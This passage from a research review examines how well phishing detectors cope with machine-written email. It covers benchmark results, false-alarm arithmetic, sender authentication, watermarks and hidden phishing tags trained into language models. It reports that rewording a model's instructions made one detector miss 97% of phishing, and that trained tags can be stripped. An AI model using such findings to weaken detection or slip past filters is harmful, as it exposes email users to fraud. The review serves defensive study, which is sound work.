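(1 − f)^18 = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) = 0.153

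At that rate, someone who receives 40 harmless emails a day would lose six of them. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the researchers would have needed to test about 300 harmless emails with no false alarms.

### Why it helps to mention suspicion

The wording of the question makes a large difference to how well language models detect phishing. In an earlier test, Heiding and colleagues gave five language models 20 emails each, including five harmless ones. They asked each model to describe the intention of each email and to rate how suspicious it was. The models did much better when asked about suspicion, and Claude classified all 20 emails correctly.

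*Devising and Detecting Phishing* had reported the same pattern in 2023. The researchers tested an earlier version of Claude on only four phishing emails written by GPT-4. It recognised one as malicious when asked for the emails' intent, and all four when asked how likely they were to be suspicious.

A likely explanation is that a question about an email's intention can have an innocent answer. A model could reasonably reply that the fern catalogue email is meant to get Ines to check some corrections, because that is the pretext. Asking whether the email is suspicious directs the model to assess whether the pretext is true.

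Asking a model whether an email is suspicious could also lead it to flag every email. Heiding and colleagues conclude that this question did not increase false positives, but they also report that it led Mistral's model to wrongly flag many harmless emails. The test included only five harmless emails, too few to show which result is more typical.

### Newer models and a larger test

The benchmark by Toth and colleagues is much better for measuring false alarms, because it contains thousands of harmless emails. The models had to label each email as phishing, spam or valid:

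| Model | Phishing F1, subject and text only | Phishing F1, with sender, links and attachment names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 89.3% | 91.7% |

Gemini mistook 398 valid emails for phishing. If a third of the 23,100 emails were valid, its false-positive rate was about 5%, falling to about 3% when it was also given the sender, links and attachment names. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would have a nearly 40% chance of classifying all 18 of Heiding and colleagues' harmless emails correctly.

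Gemini correctly labelled all seven versions of an email, the original and six machine-written variants, in 61% of cases, and Qwen in 53%. In most failures, the models labelled spam as valid, which is a fairly harmless mistake and often a matter of opinion. More seriously, Qwen labelled all seven versions of 43 phishing emails as valid when it had only the subject and text.

The labels were not always right either. With the extra details, Gemini judged every version of one supposed phishing email to be valid. Toth and colleagues found that the original, which came from a public phishing collection, was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. As detectors improve, mislabelled emails will make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

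### Turning persuasion into features

A language model's judgements can also serve as features for an ordinary classifier. Eskandarian and colleagues describe a system by Nahmias and colleagues that asks several language models a set of questions about each email. People wrote the questions, based on persuasion principles common in phishing. The answers become a list of numbers, so the lure about the ferns might score 0.1 for urgency, 0.2 for authority and 0.7 for familiarity (invented figures).

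The system can classify a new email by finding the labelled emails with the most similar numbers and choosing their most common label. Nahmias and colleagues trained it only on older phishing and harmless email, then tested it on 333 machine-written spear-phishing emails. It caught 96% of them and had an F1 score of 91%. If both figures describe the same classifier, its precision was about 86%, so roughly one in seven flagged emails was harmless.

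Scoring messages for persuasion could work on unfamiliar lures because attackers can change their wording more easily than they can avoid persuasion. But honest people also use persuasion, and a charity's appeal before a deadline may score higher for urgency than an invitation from an invented colleague. At Braunschweig, people who had clicked on personalised lures said they had felt little pressure, so a relevant lure that doesn't press the reader may give this kind of detector little to find.

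The questions also vary in usefulness. Eskandarian and colleagues used similar ones to check the phishing emails they had generated. They found that the answers to questions about suspicious links and urgency agreed well with the correct labels, while the answers to some others did not. Writing good questions takes time, and putting them to several large models makes each email expensive to check.

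Asking a language model a single question about each email is much cheaper. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. An organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day would pay $168 a day for GPT-5. They calculate that, if very few clicks lead to a loss, screening pays for itself when phishing makes up at least 0.7% to 2.6% of email, depending on the model. If more clicks lead to a loss, it pays for itself even when phishing makes up less than 0.2%. A mail provider could reduce the cost further by using a small classifier for the obvious cases and a language model for the rest.

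### When honest email is machine-written too

Heiding and colleagues also asked language models how likely it was that an AI had written each email, and the models answered less accurately than when asked whether the email was suspicious. Claude recognised emails written by GPT-3.5 more easily than those written by newer models, which suggests that the task is getting harder.

Dedicated authorship detectors have also been inaccurate. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, which Brissett and Wall give as 26%. It was particularly unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and many lures are shorter than that. Brissett and Wall also cite a comparison of 14 detection tools in which the best was right less than 80% of the time.

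Even an accurate authorship detector becomes a worse phishing filter as more honest people use AI to write their email. Fyxer's *Almost half of U.S. office workers say AI has increased their work* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,000 people, 30% of whom used AI to write emails, according to TechInformed. Fyxer sells an AI email assistant, so it has an interest in the subject, but the figure is plausible. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of US workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, including writing.

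The 30% is a share of people. The share of emails could be quite different, because some people use AI for every message and others only for the occasional difficult one. In an Omni Calculator survey of 921 US workers, 52% of senior leaders used AI for work communication several times a day, compared with 22% of employees who did not manage anyone.

Suppose an authorship detector catches 90% of machine-written emails and wrongly flags only 2% of human-written ones. Suppose also that 100 of every 10,000 emails are phishing, and that machines wrote half of those. The detector will flag 46 of the phishing emails, but the number of harmless emails it flags depends on how many of them are machine-written:

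| Machine-written share of harmless email | Harmless emails flagged | Share of flagged emails that are phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 198 | 19% |
| 15% | 1,505 | 3% |
| 30% | 2,812 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 4,554 | 1% |

In the last row, machines write the same share of harmless email as of phishing. An email that the detector flags is therefore no more likely to be phishing than one picked at random, and a better detector would not change that. Machine authorship is useful evidence of phishing only while attackers use AI more than other senders do.

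Human writing is also becoming harder to distinguish from machine writing. In the Omni Calculator survey, 30% of workers had caught themselves writing or talking in an "AI style" without using a tool, and 40% said small typos had disappeared from their messages since they adopted AI. A detector that treats clean, formal prose as suspicious will increasingly flag people who have become used to writing that way.

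A sudden change in a known sender's style also becomes a weaker clue. Once Tomas drafts half of his emails with a chatbot, polished paragraphs under his name will no longer make Ines suspicious or trigger a detector trained on his emails.

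## How reliable are detectors on messages unlike those they were trained on?

Detectors are usually less reliable, and sometimes far less reliable, on unfamiliar email. Nine of the ten detectors in a recent benchmark scored lower on machine-written phishing than on human-written phishing. In another study, a classifier made almost no mistakes on email from its training years, but it wrongly flagged harmless email from later years about 60 times as often.

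Laboratory scores reveal little about how detectors perform on unfamiliar messages. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that includes four email detectors with reported accuracies between 97% and 99.5%. Results from deployed filters are harder to find. Most of the lures that Czybik and colleagues sent at Braunschweig arrived, but that is not evidence of how well the university's spam filter works.

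### Why delivery at Braunschweig didn't test the filter

The university had put the sending server on the filter's list of approved senders, so the filter let the lures through regardless of their wording. Their delivery therefore doesn't show whether the filter could have recognised them, or whether a language model's writing helps a lure get past a filter.

Even without that exemption, the lures would have tested only part of the filter. Their links led to a page that explained the exercise and gave advice about phishing, so a filter that opens links to look for malware or a fake sign-in form would have found neither. The same filter might well stop many real attacks, because their links do lead to malware or fake forms.

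A test of the wording would also need a control, such as crude, well-known phishing texts sent from the same server with the same harmless links. If those also got through, the quality of the writing would have made no difference.

### Ten detectors on unfamiliar email

Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors on public collections of email that, as far as anyone has reported, were not part of the detectors' training data. Five came from academic papers. The other five were tools intended for practical use, including the open-source filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd, but not large commercial filters such as Gmail's. The researchers ran every detector as released, without retraining.

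They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of mistake into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP is the number of phishing emails the detector catches, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless emails it lets through, and FP is the number it flags. A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a detector that gets every email wrong scores −1.

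Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails are phishing. A program that calls every email harmless is right 90% of the time, but its MCC is 0. (Strictly, the formula divides by zero in this case, and the usual convention is to count the result as 0.) A detector that catches 90 of the phishing emails and flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones does much better:

(90 × 855 − 45 × 10) ÷ √(135 × 100 × 900 × 865) = 0.75

SecureNet, an academic detector based on a language model, had the best score on human-written phishing, 0.78, but scored 0.53 on machine-written phishing. If phishing and harmless emails were equally common and SecureNet handled both equally well, these scores would mean it labelled 89% and 76% of emails correctly. Only Phishing Email Agent did better on machine-written phishing, and its score was still poor, rising from 0.22 to 0.27.

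These drops may not be due to machine authorship. The human-written and machine-written emails came from different collections, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate authorship from other differences between the datasets.

The MCC also depends on how common phishing is. A detector with 97% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an MCC of 0.96 if half the emails are phishing, but only 0.56 if one in 200 is. The same detector would therefore score differently on two collections with different shares of phishing, even if its recall and false-positive rate were the same on both.

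### Changing only the generator

Another part of the benchmark avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues kept the instructions and the procedure the same and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing. These are the MCCs of five of the detectors:

| Generator | SecureNet | PhishingV3 | ScamLLM | Rspamd | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
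| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Claude | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Ministral | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

SecureNet did fairly well on emails from Llama and Ministral, but badly on those from Claude and DeepSeek. PhishingV3 worked about equally well on emails from five of the generators but was nearly useless on DeepSeek's, the ones on which Rspamd did best. Testing PhishingV3 only on Llama's emails would not have revealed this weakness.

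Rspamd's scores of exactly 0 probably mean it gave every email the same label. ScamLLM was the steadiest of the stronger detectors, which is a little surprising because its developers designed it to screen people's requests to chatbots.

On DeepSeek's emails, SecureNet and XGBoost had almost the same MCC, although SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing and XGBoost caught 87.8%. If about half of the test emails were phishing, the scores imply that SecureNet flagged almost no harmless emails, while XGBoost flagged roughly 70% of them. Neither would be much use in an inbox, although XGBoost would look excellent if judged by recall alone.

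This XGBoost classifier comes from Teesside University's study, where it was 96% accurate. That accuracy would normally correspond to an MCC of about 0.92 on a balanced set of emails. With the six generators in the table, its MCC never exceeded 0.23.

The generators' habits probably explain some of the differences. A direct instruction about a link or page appeared in 37% of GPT-5.4's phishing emails and 84% of Gemini's, although both models received the same instructions. A detector trained on one generator's output can easily mistake that generator's habits for signs of phishing.

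A detector's reliability also depends on how a message has been reworded. Chen and colleagues compared three collections in which language models had reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in different ways. The detector ScamLLM scored 0.57 on one collection and 0.01 on another.

### When harmless email is persuasive too

Some detectors look for persuasion instead of particular words, which ought to help with unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues used a program to score emails for 21 pairs of persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority combined with a friendly tone. In human-written email, all 21 pairs were stronger in phishing than in harmless messages.

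In machine-written email, only two pairs were still stronger in phishing, and only slightly. Twelve were stronger in harmless messages, and the other seven showed no clear difference. The language models had made the phishing more persuasive, but they had strengthened most pairs even more in the harmless email. If a chatbot makes Tomas's genuine note about the fern catalogue warmer and more authoritative, a detector that treats warmth and authority as signs of phishing will rate the note as more suspicious.

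The scores came from an automatic program and the differences were small, so persuasion could still be a clue. But developers who use it need to train and test their detectors on harmless email written by language models, as well as on machine-written phishing.

### Rewritten phishing in 2024

Detectors already had trouble with reworded phishing two years ago. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing emails from an old public archive and mixed them with 600 harmless emails, which they left unchanged. They tried two kinds of rewriting, and the more damaging one had these effects on accuracy:

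| Detector | Original phishing | Rewritten phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | 96.8% | 88.0% |
| Proofpoint | 96.2% | 88.6% |
| SpamAssassin | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| Logistic regression | 93.6% | 84.5% |
| Support vector machine | 91.4% | 80.3% |

The support vector machine, like logistic regression, is a simple classifier that learns from word frequencies. Five language models used as detectors also got worse, by about 5 to 14 percentage points in one test.

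These figures understate the damage, because only the phishing emails changed and they made up half the set. Each percentage point of accuracy lost therefore means that the detector missed two more of every 100 phishing emails. Gmail's filter missed nearly 18 more per 100, and the support vector machine missed 22 more.

Some of this loss may have little to do with AI. The original emails had been public for years, so the filters may have recognised them from earlier copies, and any new wording would have removed that advantage. The study didn't include emails rewritten by people, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the language model. The filters have also changed since 2024, so the table is a poor guide to how Gmail performs today.

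Retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy. When Afane and colleagues added machine-rewritten phishing to the training data, three simple classifiers improved by about 10–13%, and the support vector machine reached 94.4%. But this test contained only rewritten phishing, so a program that flagged every email would have scored 100%. The new training emails were also rewritten in a similar way to the test emails, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise those particular rewrites, which would help less against a different model.

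### Old email in the training data

Most widely used public email collections date from before 2010, according to Toth and colleagues. The Enron archive stops in 2002, and the SpamAssassin collection is from 2003. A detector trained only on them gets no examples of notices from video-meeting services or harmless emails polished by a chatbot.

Kulal and colleagues measured what happens when the email is newer than the training data. They trained classifiers on phishing from 2005–2014 and on Enron's office email from 1997 to mid-2001. They first tested them on other emails from the same periods, then on phishing from 2015–2024 and Enron email from 2001–2002. Their best classifier in the first test, a small neural network, did as follows:

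| | Same periods as training | Later email |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99.4% | 93.1% |
| Precision | 99.6% | 77.2% |
| False-positive rate | 0.09% | 5.5% |
| F1 | 99.5% | 84.4% |

The network still caught most of the newer phishing, which is fairly impressive given that some of it was almost 20 years newer than the oldest training examples. The false positives are more worrying. The later harmless emails also came from Enron and were only a year or so newer than the earlier ones, but the network flagged them about 60 times as often (the false-positive rates follow from the other published figures). Enron was collapsing at the time, which may have changed what its employees wrote about.

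Accuracy reflects little of this decline. The network labelled 94.3% of the later emails correctly, but labelling every email harmless would have been correct 83.3% of the time.

Small improvements in laboratory tests can also disappear or reverse on unfamiliar email. Kulal and colleagues added a step that corrected spelling and split words that had run together. It raised the neural network's F1 from 99.2% to 99.5% on email from the training periods, but lowered it from 86.6% to 84.4% on later email. A developer who looked only at the first test would have chosen the version that did worse on later email. The step did help several of the other classifiers on later email.

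Accuracy can drop even more on newer synthetic email. Toth and colleagues cite a study by Pajola and colleagues in which simple classifiers trained on old collections lost up to 40 percentage points on emails written by a language model.

Large language models may also score higher on old public emails partly because they memorised them in training. Toth and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-72B did noticeably worse on private emails from 2026 than on emails from public collections, and they suspect that the public emails were in the model's training data. The private emails might have been harder, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did about equally well on both, which makes this explanation less likely.

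### Test emails from one generator

Researchers can have a language model write the test emails instead of using old archives, but the resulting emails can be too uniform. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 language models as detectors on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the text of all the phishing emails, so the results may partly reflect how that model writes.

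Litvak's rules for generating harmless emails excluded urgency, requests to verify something and requests for passwords. Real inboxes contain all of these. People ask for password reset links, and finance departments chase overdue invoices. A test without such emails leaves out the harmless messages that a detector is most likely to flag.

In 98.4% of the harmless emails, the links also went to the sender's own domain. One set of instructions told the models to rely mainly on that match. With those instructions, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails in the benchmark and flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones.

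Litvak then tried the same instructions on 100 harmless emails that linked to other domains, such as those of document-sharing and meeting tools. GPT-4o-mini flagged 72% of them. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast flagged 89%, up from 1.1% on the benchmark. If Tomas shared the real fern catalogue through an outside file service, a detector set up this way would probably warn Ines.

The extra emails were also synthetic. An ordinary inbox contains both kinds, and if a fifth of its harmless emails linked to other domains, GPT-4o-mini's overall false-positive rate would be about 17%, more than four times the benchmark figure.

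### Choosing which emails to keep

Kulal and colleagues also tested their classifiers on emails written by GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models' safeguards often made their phishing emails unconvincing, so the researchers read about 300 and kept 88.

The motive for discarding emails was reasonable, because an email that isn't really phishing shouldn't count as a miss. But the emails that looked least like phishing to a person may also have been the ones a classifier would have let through. Discarding them could have made the test easier, and without results for the other 200 or so emails, nobody can tell by how much.

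The classifiers caught between 47% and 100% of the 88 emails, depending on how they converted words into numbers and whether they used the spelling step. With so many combinations, the highest score is partly luck. All 88 emails were phishing, so the test can't measure the false-positive rate, and a combination that caught all of them might also have flagged most legitimate machine-written email.

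### Changing a language model's instructions

Rewriting a language model's instructions can change how well it detects phishing, without retraining and sometimes without the developer intending it. GPT-4o-mini missed fewer than 1% of Litvak's phishing emails when instructed to put security first, but 97% of the same emails when instructed to be an efficient assistant that avoids delays.

GPT-4o-mini was an extreme case. Averaged over all 11 models, the share of phishing emails they missed ranged from 7% with the security instructions to 55% with the efficiency instructions. But with the security instructions, the models also flagged 57% of the harmless emails, so much of their apparent skill at catching phishing came from flagging more emails of every kind.

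This complicates one of Litvak's other conclusions, that narrow instructions can make a good detector worse. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from 94.6% to 75.4% when it was instructed to focus on whether the links matched the sender. But with the more general instructions, it also flagged 81% of harmless emails. A detector that flags so many emails is bound to catch most phishing, so the higher recall is weak evidence that it was a good detector.

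The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and models available in December 2026 may be less sensitive to their instructions. Until someone tests that, a language-model detector's score applies only to one model with one set of instructions. A company that changes either should repeat the test. The risk is probably greatest for general email assistants, whose developers may not have considered that the assistant's instructions affect how well it detects phishing.

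### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that keeps its laboratory scores will raise many false alarms, because phishing is rare in ordinary email. Suppose 50 of 10,000 emails are phishing, and a detector has 97% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

- phishing caught: 0.97 × 50 = 48.5
- harmless emails flagged: 0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5
- share of alarms that are false: 99.5 ÷ (48.5 + 99.5) = 67%

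So about two alarms in three are false. If half of the 10,000 emails had been phishing, as in many laboratory tests, only about one alarm in 100 would have been false, even though the detector's error rates would be the same.

Accuracy is nearly meaningless here. This detector labels 99.0% of the emails correctly, while a program that never flags anything scores 99.5%.

Rare phishing also magnifies the effect of unfamiliar email. The next table applies the rates from Kulal and colleagues' two tests to the same 10,000 emails:

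| Detector | Phishing caught | Harmless emails flagged | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 48 or 49 | about 100 | 67% |
| Kulal and colleagues' network, familiar email | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Kulal and colleagues' network, later email | 47 | about 550 | 92% |

On later email the network catches only three fewer phishing messages, but its false alarms rise from 9 to about 550. A developer who measured only recall would see almost no change, even though users would notice the extra false alarms on the first day.

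The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens to flagged emails. A filter that deletes them needs a very low rate, but one that sends them to a second, slower detector can make many more mistakes, as long as the second detector doesn't make the same ones.

### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would use only emails newer than everything in the training data. The phishing and harmless emails should come from the same organisations and months, so that a detector can't score well by recognising old office email. Both groups should include human-written and machine-written messages, and at least one generator should be absent from the training data.

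The harmless emails in a test should include ones that are easily mistaken for phishing, such as genuine password resets, overdue invoices and documents shared through outside services. The test should also include many harmless emails, because ruling out a false-positive rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would require a detector to label about 3,000 of them without a single error.

Researchers should fix the detector's instructions and cut-off score before they see the test emails. They should also publish the results for any generated emails they discard. They should report how many phishing emails the detector caught and missed, and how many legitimate emails it flagged and passed, so that an organisation can work out how many alarms would be false given the share of its own email that is phishing.

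Chen and colleagues varied the generator, Kulal and colleagues separated the years, and Toth and colleagues included machine-written versions of harmless email, but nobody has yet combined all of this.

The last step is to run the detector on live email, where missed phishing is very hard to count. With 50 phishing emails in 10,000 and a recall of 97%, only about one in 6,600 of the unflagged emails is phishing, so staff would have to read thousands of messages to find one. Sending simulated lures through the filter and counting how many arrive would be much easier. This is a fair test of the whole filter only if the filter treats the sending server like any other and the links lead to pages that resemble real phishing sites closely enough for the filter to recognise them, and the Braunschweig deliveries met neither condition.

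## What can be detected without relying on the wording?

A mail system can check where a message came from, whether it resembles the supposed sender's earlier mail, and whether the organisation it names uses the sending address. It can also detect when the same unknown sender writes to hundreds of employees. Better prose doesn't help a lure pass any of these checks. The makers of language models can also hide signals in text, but only in what their own models generate.

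### Sender authentication

A sender can put any text in the "From" address of an email. Checks such as SPF (Sender Policy Framework) and DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) limit this. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving system compares the delivering server with that list. With DKIM, the sending domain adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks with a key that the domain publishes. A valid signature shows that the domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

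SPF checks a separate return address, and a DKIM signature can belong to any domain, so neither covers the From address that the reader sees. DMARC adds a check on the domain in that address. Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches it. The domain's owner also publishes a preference for how receivers should handle messages that fail, such as quarantine or rejection, but receivers don't have to follow it.

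Suppose Ines, the botanist, receives four messages that seem to come from her colleague Tomas, and that everyone involved has set up their own domain correctly:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas writes from the museum's system | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A fraudster forges the museum's address | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | Fail |
| A fraudster writes from a look-alike domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
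| A fraudster writes from Tomas's hijacked account | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The look-alike domain passes all three checks because the fraudster owns it and can publish the domain's server list and key. The checks correctly confirm that the message came from that domain, but they don't test whether the domain belongs to the museum. Herr and Levine state that DMARC doesn't address look-alike domains or misuse of the name displayed beside the address.

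Most phishing seems not to forge the sender's address. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10% of the emails in one public phishing collection did so, which means even perfect use of DMARC would have stopped only about a tenth of them. But forgery may be rare partly because DMARC blocks it, so the low figure is no reason to stop using DMARC.

Phishing from a hijacked account is harder still to detect, because the message really does come from Tomas's account. *That Ain't You* (2014) proposed a system that runs on the sender's mail server and learns how each person normally uses email in order to block such messages. It needs at least 1,000 emails per sender to work well, so it would take a long time to protect a new employee.

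### Does the message resemble the sender's earlier mail?

A receiver can also profile the people who write to it. Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reading Between The Lines*, using 46 types of trait taken from the structure of emails, not their text. Some reflect the sender's habits, such as copying in other people or attaching certain kinds of file. Others come from the email program, such as the order of the technical headers and the encoding of accented letters. The rest describe the route, including the servers and time zones a message passed through.

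For each email, the program marks every possible trait as present or absent. The distance between two emails is the number of traits on which they differ. Suppose a message under Tomas's name differs from his earlier emails in 45 traits, but from another correspondent's in only 12 (invented figures). The program classifies the message as the other person's and flags the mismatch. In the actual data, most senders in the same mailbox differed by more than 40 traits on average.

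Gascon and colleagues tested two classifiers on 760,603 emails from 17,381 senders in 92 mailboxes. The first used the most similar earlier emails and could work with a single example. The second, a support vector machine, needed at least five. To imitate forgeries, the researchers took real emails and relabelled them with the address of someone the recipient knew. With the false-positive rate held at 0.01%, the classifiers caught these shares of the forgeries:

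| What the forger had to copy from | Most similar emails | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| No email from the sender's domain | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Email from someone else at that domain | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Email from the sender | 48.1% | 30.1% |

One false alarm in 10,000 emails is a far lower rate than most text classifiers achieve. An email's route was the most useful kind of trait and is also the hardest to fake, because the servers it passes through add information that the forger can't remove.

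However, the test covered only forged addresses of known senders, which DMARC can now block. Only 4.3% of the emails in the study carried a DKIM signature, so the method was more needed in 2018. The method would not have helped at Braunschweig, where the invented senders had never written to anyone and so had no profile to compare the emails with.

### Does the claimed identity match the address?

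Liu and colleagues' detector, PiMRef, checks the sender's claimed identity against a database of 3,650 identities and 4,536 email domains. A model first finds the phrases in which the sender claims an identity, along with any request to click, reply or open something. PiMRef raises an alarm if the message makes such a request and its real sending domain isn't among those listed for the claimed organisation.

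When a message claims to come from inside the recipient's organisation, the program compares the sender's domain with the recipient's. The fern lure would fail this test if it presented Tomas as a colleague but came from a look-alike domain. Claims to be internal are common. Without this comparison, recall on one set of older phishing messages fell from 91% to 65%.

Liu and colleagues also generated 14,672 personalised lures from the public profiles of 681 researchers, without sending them to anyone. Each lure impersonated a real organisation. They compared PiMRef with several other detectors, including one that asks GPT-4 to judge each email:

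| Detector | Personalised lures caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PiMRef | 86.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 9.9% |
| HelpHed, a feature-based classifier | 96.3% | 14.6% |
| Rspamd | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The paper's abstract gives PiMRef's false-positive rate as 0.81%, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to SpamAssassin.

Ignoring style was an advantage in a second test, in which a model rearranged 500 of the lures, moving the greeting, the request and the link but keeping the claimed identity. PiMRef still caught 81%, while GPT-4 caught 48% and HelpHed, which had the best recall in the table, caught under 2%.

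Legitimate organisations cause false alarms when they send mail from another company's domain. For example, The Wall Street Journal has sent newsletters from the domain of its parent, Dow Jones. In a larger set of 90,155 harmless emails, PiMRef flagged 250, or 0.28%, and ten frequent senders accounted for 216 of those. A short list of approved addresses would therefore remove most of the false alarms in that set.

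In a small field test, PiMRef ran on the computers of three volunteers, who received 9,369 emails. Liu and colleagues report that 90.29% of its alarms were correct, which is consistent with 93 correct alarms and 10 false ones. But 87 of the 93 were for lures the researchers had sent, and only six were for real phishing emails. Without the researchers' lures, 10 of 16 alarms would have been false. Still, ten false alarms in over 9,000 harmless emails is a very good result.

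The method's main weakness is that it needs a real organisation to compare with. A list of known domains can't be used to disprove the identity of a sender who claims to represent an invented research institute, for example. While building their set of lures, Liu and colleagues discarded 5,758 that named nonexistent organisations. In another collection of 8,308 machine-written phishing emails, only 2,529 imitated real organisations, and the reported recall of 84% covers only those. If PiMRef caught none of the others, its recall on the whole collection would be 25%.

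### Patterns across a campaign

Attackers also tend to reuse invented senders, which makes them easier to detect. Czybik and colleagues sent their personalised lures from a small set of invented senders, and say that a filter could have used the sender names as a reliable signal.

A filter can count how many people each new sender contacts. If someone who has never written to the university before emails 300 employees in two days, the filter can hold the rest of that sender's messages until a person has checked a few. Real conference organisers also write to hundreds of strangers, so the pattern justifies a closer look but doesn't prove phishing.

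An attacker could avoid the pattern by using a new sender and domain for each target, but that would bring back the cost that automation removed. If a domain costs ten dollars (an invented figure) and a lure costs three cents, buying a domain for each target would make the attack more than 300 times as expensive.

One alert recipient can also expose a whole campaign, because the security team can then search for other messages from the same sender. In the university logs that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported 5.62% of simulated phishing. At that rate, if people decide independently, the chance of at least one report among the first 50 recipients is 1 − 0.9438^50, or about 94%. This still doesn't protect the first few recipients, and people may report personalised lures less often.

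### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's host adds to the text as the model generates it. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes one common design, the green-red watermark. Before the model picks each word, the program uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. It then raises the scores of the green words slightly, so the model picks them more often. The split changes from word to word, so readers don't notice that the model is favouring some words.

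Suppose the model is about to write either "catalogue", which is red, or "list", which is green, each with a probability of 50%. If the watermark adds 2 to the score of "list", its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 88%. If "list" had started at only 0.1%, the same boost would raise it to 0.7%. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between words that were already likely, and does little harm to the meaning.

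Anyone who has the secret rule can count the green words and compare the total with what chance would produce:

z = (green words − g × N) ÷ √(N × g × (1 − g))

N is the number of words and g is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 100 words should contain about 50 green words. A text with 70 has a z of (70 − 50) ÷ 5, or 4. Chance would produce at least that many about once in 25,000 texts. A 25-word lure with 18 green words has a slightly higher green share, but chance would produce at least that many about once in 46 texts of that length. A mail filter that flagged such short messages would catch too many legitimate ones.

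A watermark also identifies the chatbot that wrote an email, not the email's purpose, so a legitimate email would carry the same mark as a lure from the same chatbot.

### Hidden tags

Paladin, a method by Pang and colleagues, trains a language model to add a hidden tag when it writes a phishing email and to leave its other output unmarked. In the simplest version, the tag is an invisible character, which a mail filter could find almost instantly without running a language model.

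Researchers tested three ways of training LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5, which anyone can download, to tag the phishing text they generate. The first method had the model imitate tagged examples, the second showed it pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the third rewarded it for adding the tag. When a request contained the words "phishing email", the imitation method worked almost perfectly, both in tagging phishing and in leaving normal text untagged.

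Results were much worse when the request asked for a deceptive email without calling it phishing. These are the shares of phishing emails that the filter then detected. Each range covers four sizes of the add-on that the researchers trained:

| Model | Imitation | Preferred and rejected pairs | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.4–14% | 44–92% | 29–43% |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.8–5% | 82–99% | 37–55% |
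| Qwen 2.5 | 1–8% | 35–43% | 30–36% |

This table contradicts the abstract's claim of over 90% accuracy across all scenarios. Even the 82–99% for LLaMA 3 is doubtful, because in the easier test the same training method led to more than 80% of that model's harmless output being classed as phishing. A filter can't use a tag that appears on nearly everything to separate phishing from harmless text.

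Pang and colleagues also tried tags made of subtle shifts in word choice. Detection approached 80% accuracy but took several hundred times as long, because the detector had to run the model. The word-choice tags survived further training better than the invisible character did. When the team retrained a tagged model on 250 untagged phishing emails, detection of the invisible character fell by more than 30 percentage points. Pang and colleagues concede that a criminal vendor who knows about the tags can remove them.

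### Screening requests

A company that hosts a model can examine requests before answering them. It can see the instructions behind a message and the same customer's other requests, which a mail filter can't. Amazon, Google and OpenAI all offer moderation tools, though Pang and colleagues note that the companies don't disclose exactly how their defences work.

A conference organiser and a fraudster may make exactly the same request for a friendly invitation to a botanist. A customer who requests thousands of such invitations, each based on a different person's profile, would stand out more, but the host would still have to distinguish a fraudster from a marketing company.

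### Models outside anyone's control

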